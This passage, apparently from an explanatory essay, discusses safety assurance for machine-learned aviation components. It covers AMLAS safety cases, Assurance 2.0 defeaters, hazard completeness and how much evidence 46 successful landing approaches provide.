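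They are honest to include incompleteness among the sources, but it has the same weakness as the category "unexpected". It covers the unlisted green LED in principle, but nobody would know from it to look for the LED.

*From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, describes a different result for a network that monitors an aircraft battery. Its developers established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative. Daw and Holloway see such results as evidence that the properties help engineers find gaps. Their reading is fair, although both have worked on developing or applying the properties. The ADIMA case study exposed specific doubts, but that did not resolve them.

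### Arguments that state their doubts

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. When the argument concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages are scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. If verification reveals a problem, they may return to the requirements or collect more data.

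As Paterson and colleagues explain, an AMLAS argument holds only under its stated assumptions. AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements from an earlier hazard analysis. Like the Overarching Properties, it therefore depends on other people having found the hazards.

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, makes the search for defeaters, or reasons why the argument might be wrong, central to the work. Developers and reviewers record each defeater they find. They can refute it, change the system to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt if they judge the possible consequences tolerable.

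For the runway detector, a statement of residual doubt might read: "We have tested nine types of runway surface and may have missed others. An untested type could cause a missed runway or an error in position. The monitor will blank the outline if the error exceeds 20 metres, but will not detect a smaller error." An authority can judge this statement, and might require a minimum visibility so that the pilot can see the runway, or reject the design because an error of 5 metres is already hazardous.

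Nobody can show that the list of defeaters is complete either. However, developers who claim completeness have little reason to keep searching, while asking for defeaters rewards people for finding gaps. Reviewers still have to make sure that a long list of minor doubts doesn't distract them from a serious one.

### Whether experience with ordinary systems counts

Authorities have never required proof of completeness for ordinary aircraft systems. Even the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures rests on an assumed number of failure conditions. Engineers also miss hazards in ordinary systems, and Caseley and colleagues suggest that finding 85% or 86% of hazards early in a project may be a reasonable result, yet commercial flying is very safe. On this view, demanding proof only for learned components would be unfair, as with structural coverage.

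The opposing view is that authorities could accept incomplete lists because they knew from long experience what those lists tended to miss and how much it mattered. Vidot and colleagues note that existing development methods rest on several decades of experience. In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with the manufacturer Leonardo Helicopters, Dalla Corte (2026) argues that some assumptions behind traditional assurance do not hold for learned components, so the industry cannot fully use its accumulated knowledge.

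Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, identifies one of these assumptions. Physical behaviour usually changes smoothly, so engineers can test a physical part at a few points and draw conclusions about the points between them. Limited testing of a learned component does not give compelling evidence about its behaviour in all conditions. Neogi also expects more rigorous development to produce better learned components, but does not consider this correlation sufficient evidence. NASA had not yet determined what evidence would be sufficient.

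Luettig and colleagues report that, under one European method for approving automatic landings in low visibility, an applicant can use at least 46 successful approaches as evidence. By themselves, 46 successes without a failure show with 90% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5%. A 5% failure rate would be far too high for routine landings, so most of the confidence must come from elsewhere, including engineers' experience with radio beams, autopilots and the way landing errors vary. If a learned detector succeeded on 46 approaches, the statistical evidence would be the same, but engineers would have much less background knowledge to add to it.

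The appeal to fairness is therefore right about proof, but it is a weaker argument against asking for more evidence, which is reasonable where there is less experience.

Pilots and engineers can judge many of the hazards from experience, because they already know what can happen when a landing aid gives a false position, whatever technology produced it. Their experience is less useful for identifying the sources within the model, because they know much less about which images will make a particular network give a false position.

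Luettig and colleagues describe the remaining difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem, because manufacturers need approval before they can fly a system and need flying experience to develop the practices that approval requires. Neogi suggests beginning with research and maintenance tools that do not affect safety. Developers could then move to in-flight functions, starting with those that have clear requirements and a way to check the output and correct it if it is wrong.

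Even then, experience may accumulate slowly, because each retraining produces a new model that may make different mistakes. Knowledge of the operating conditions remains useful for longer. If one detector misses pale runways, developers of later detectors can add runway surface to their list and test for it.
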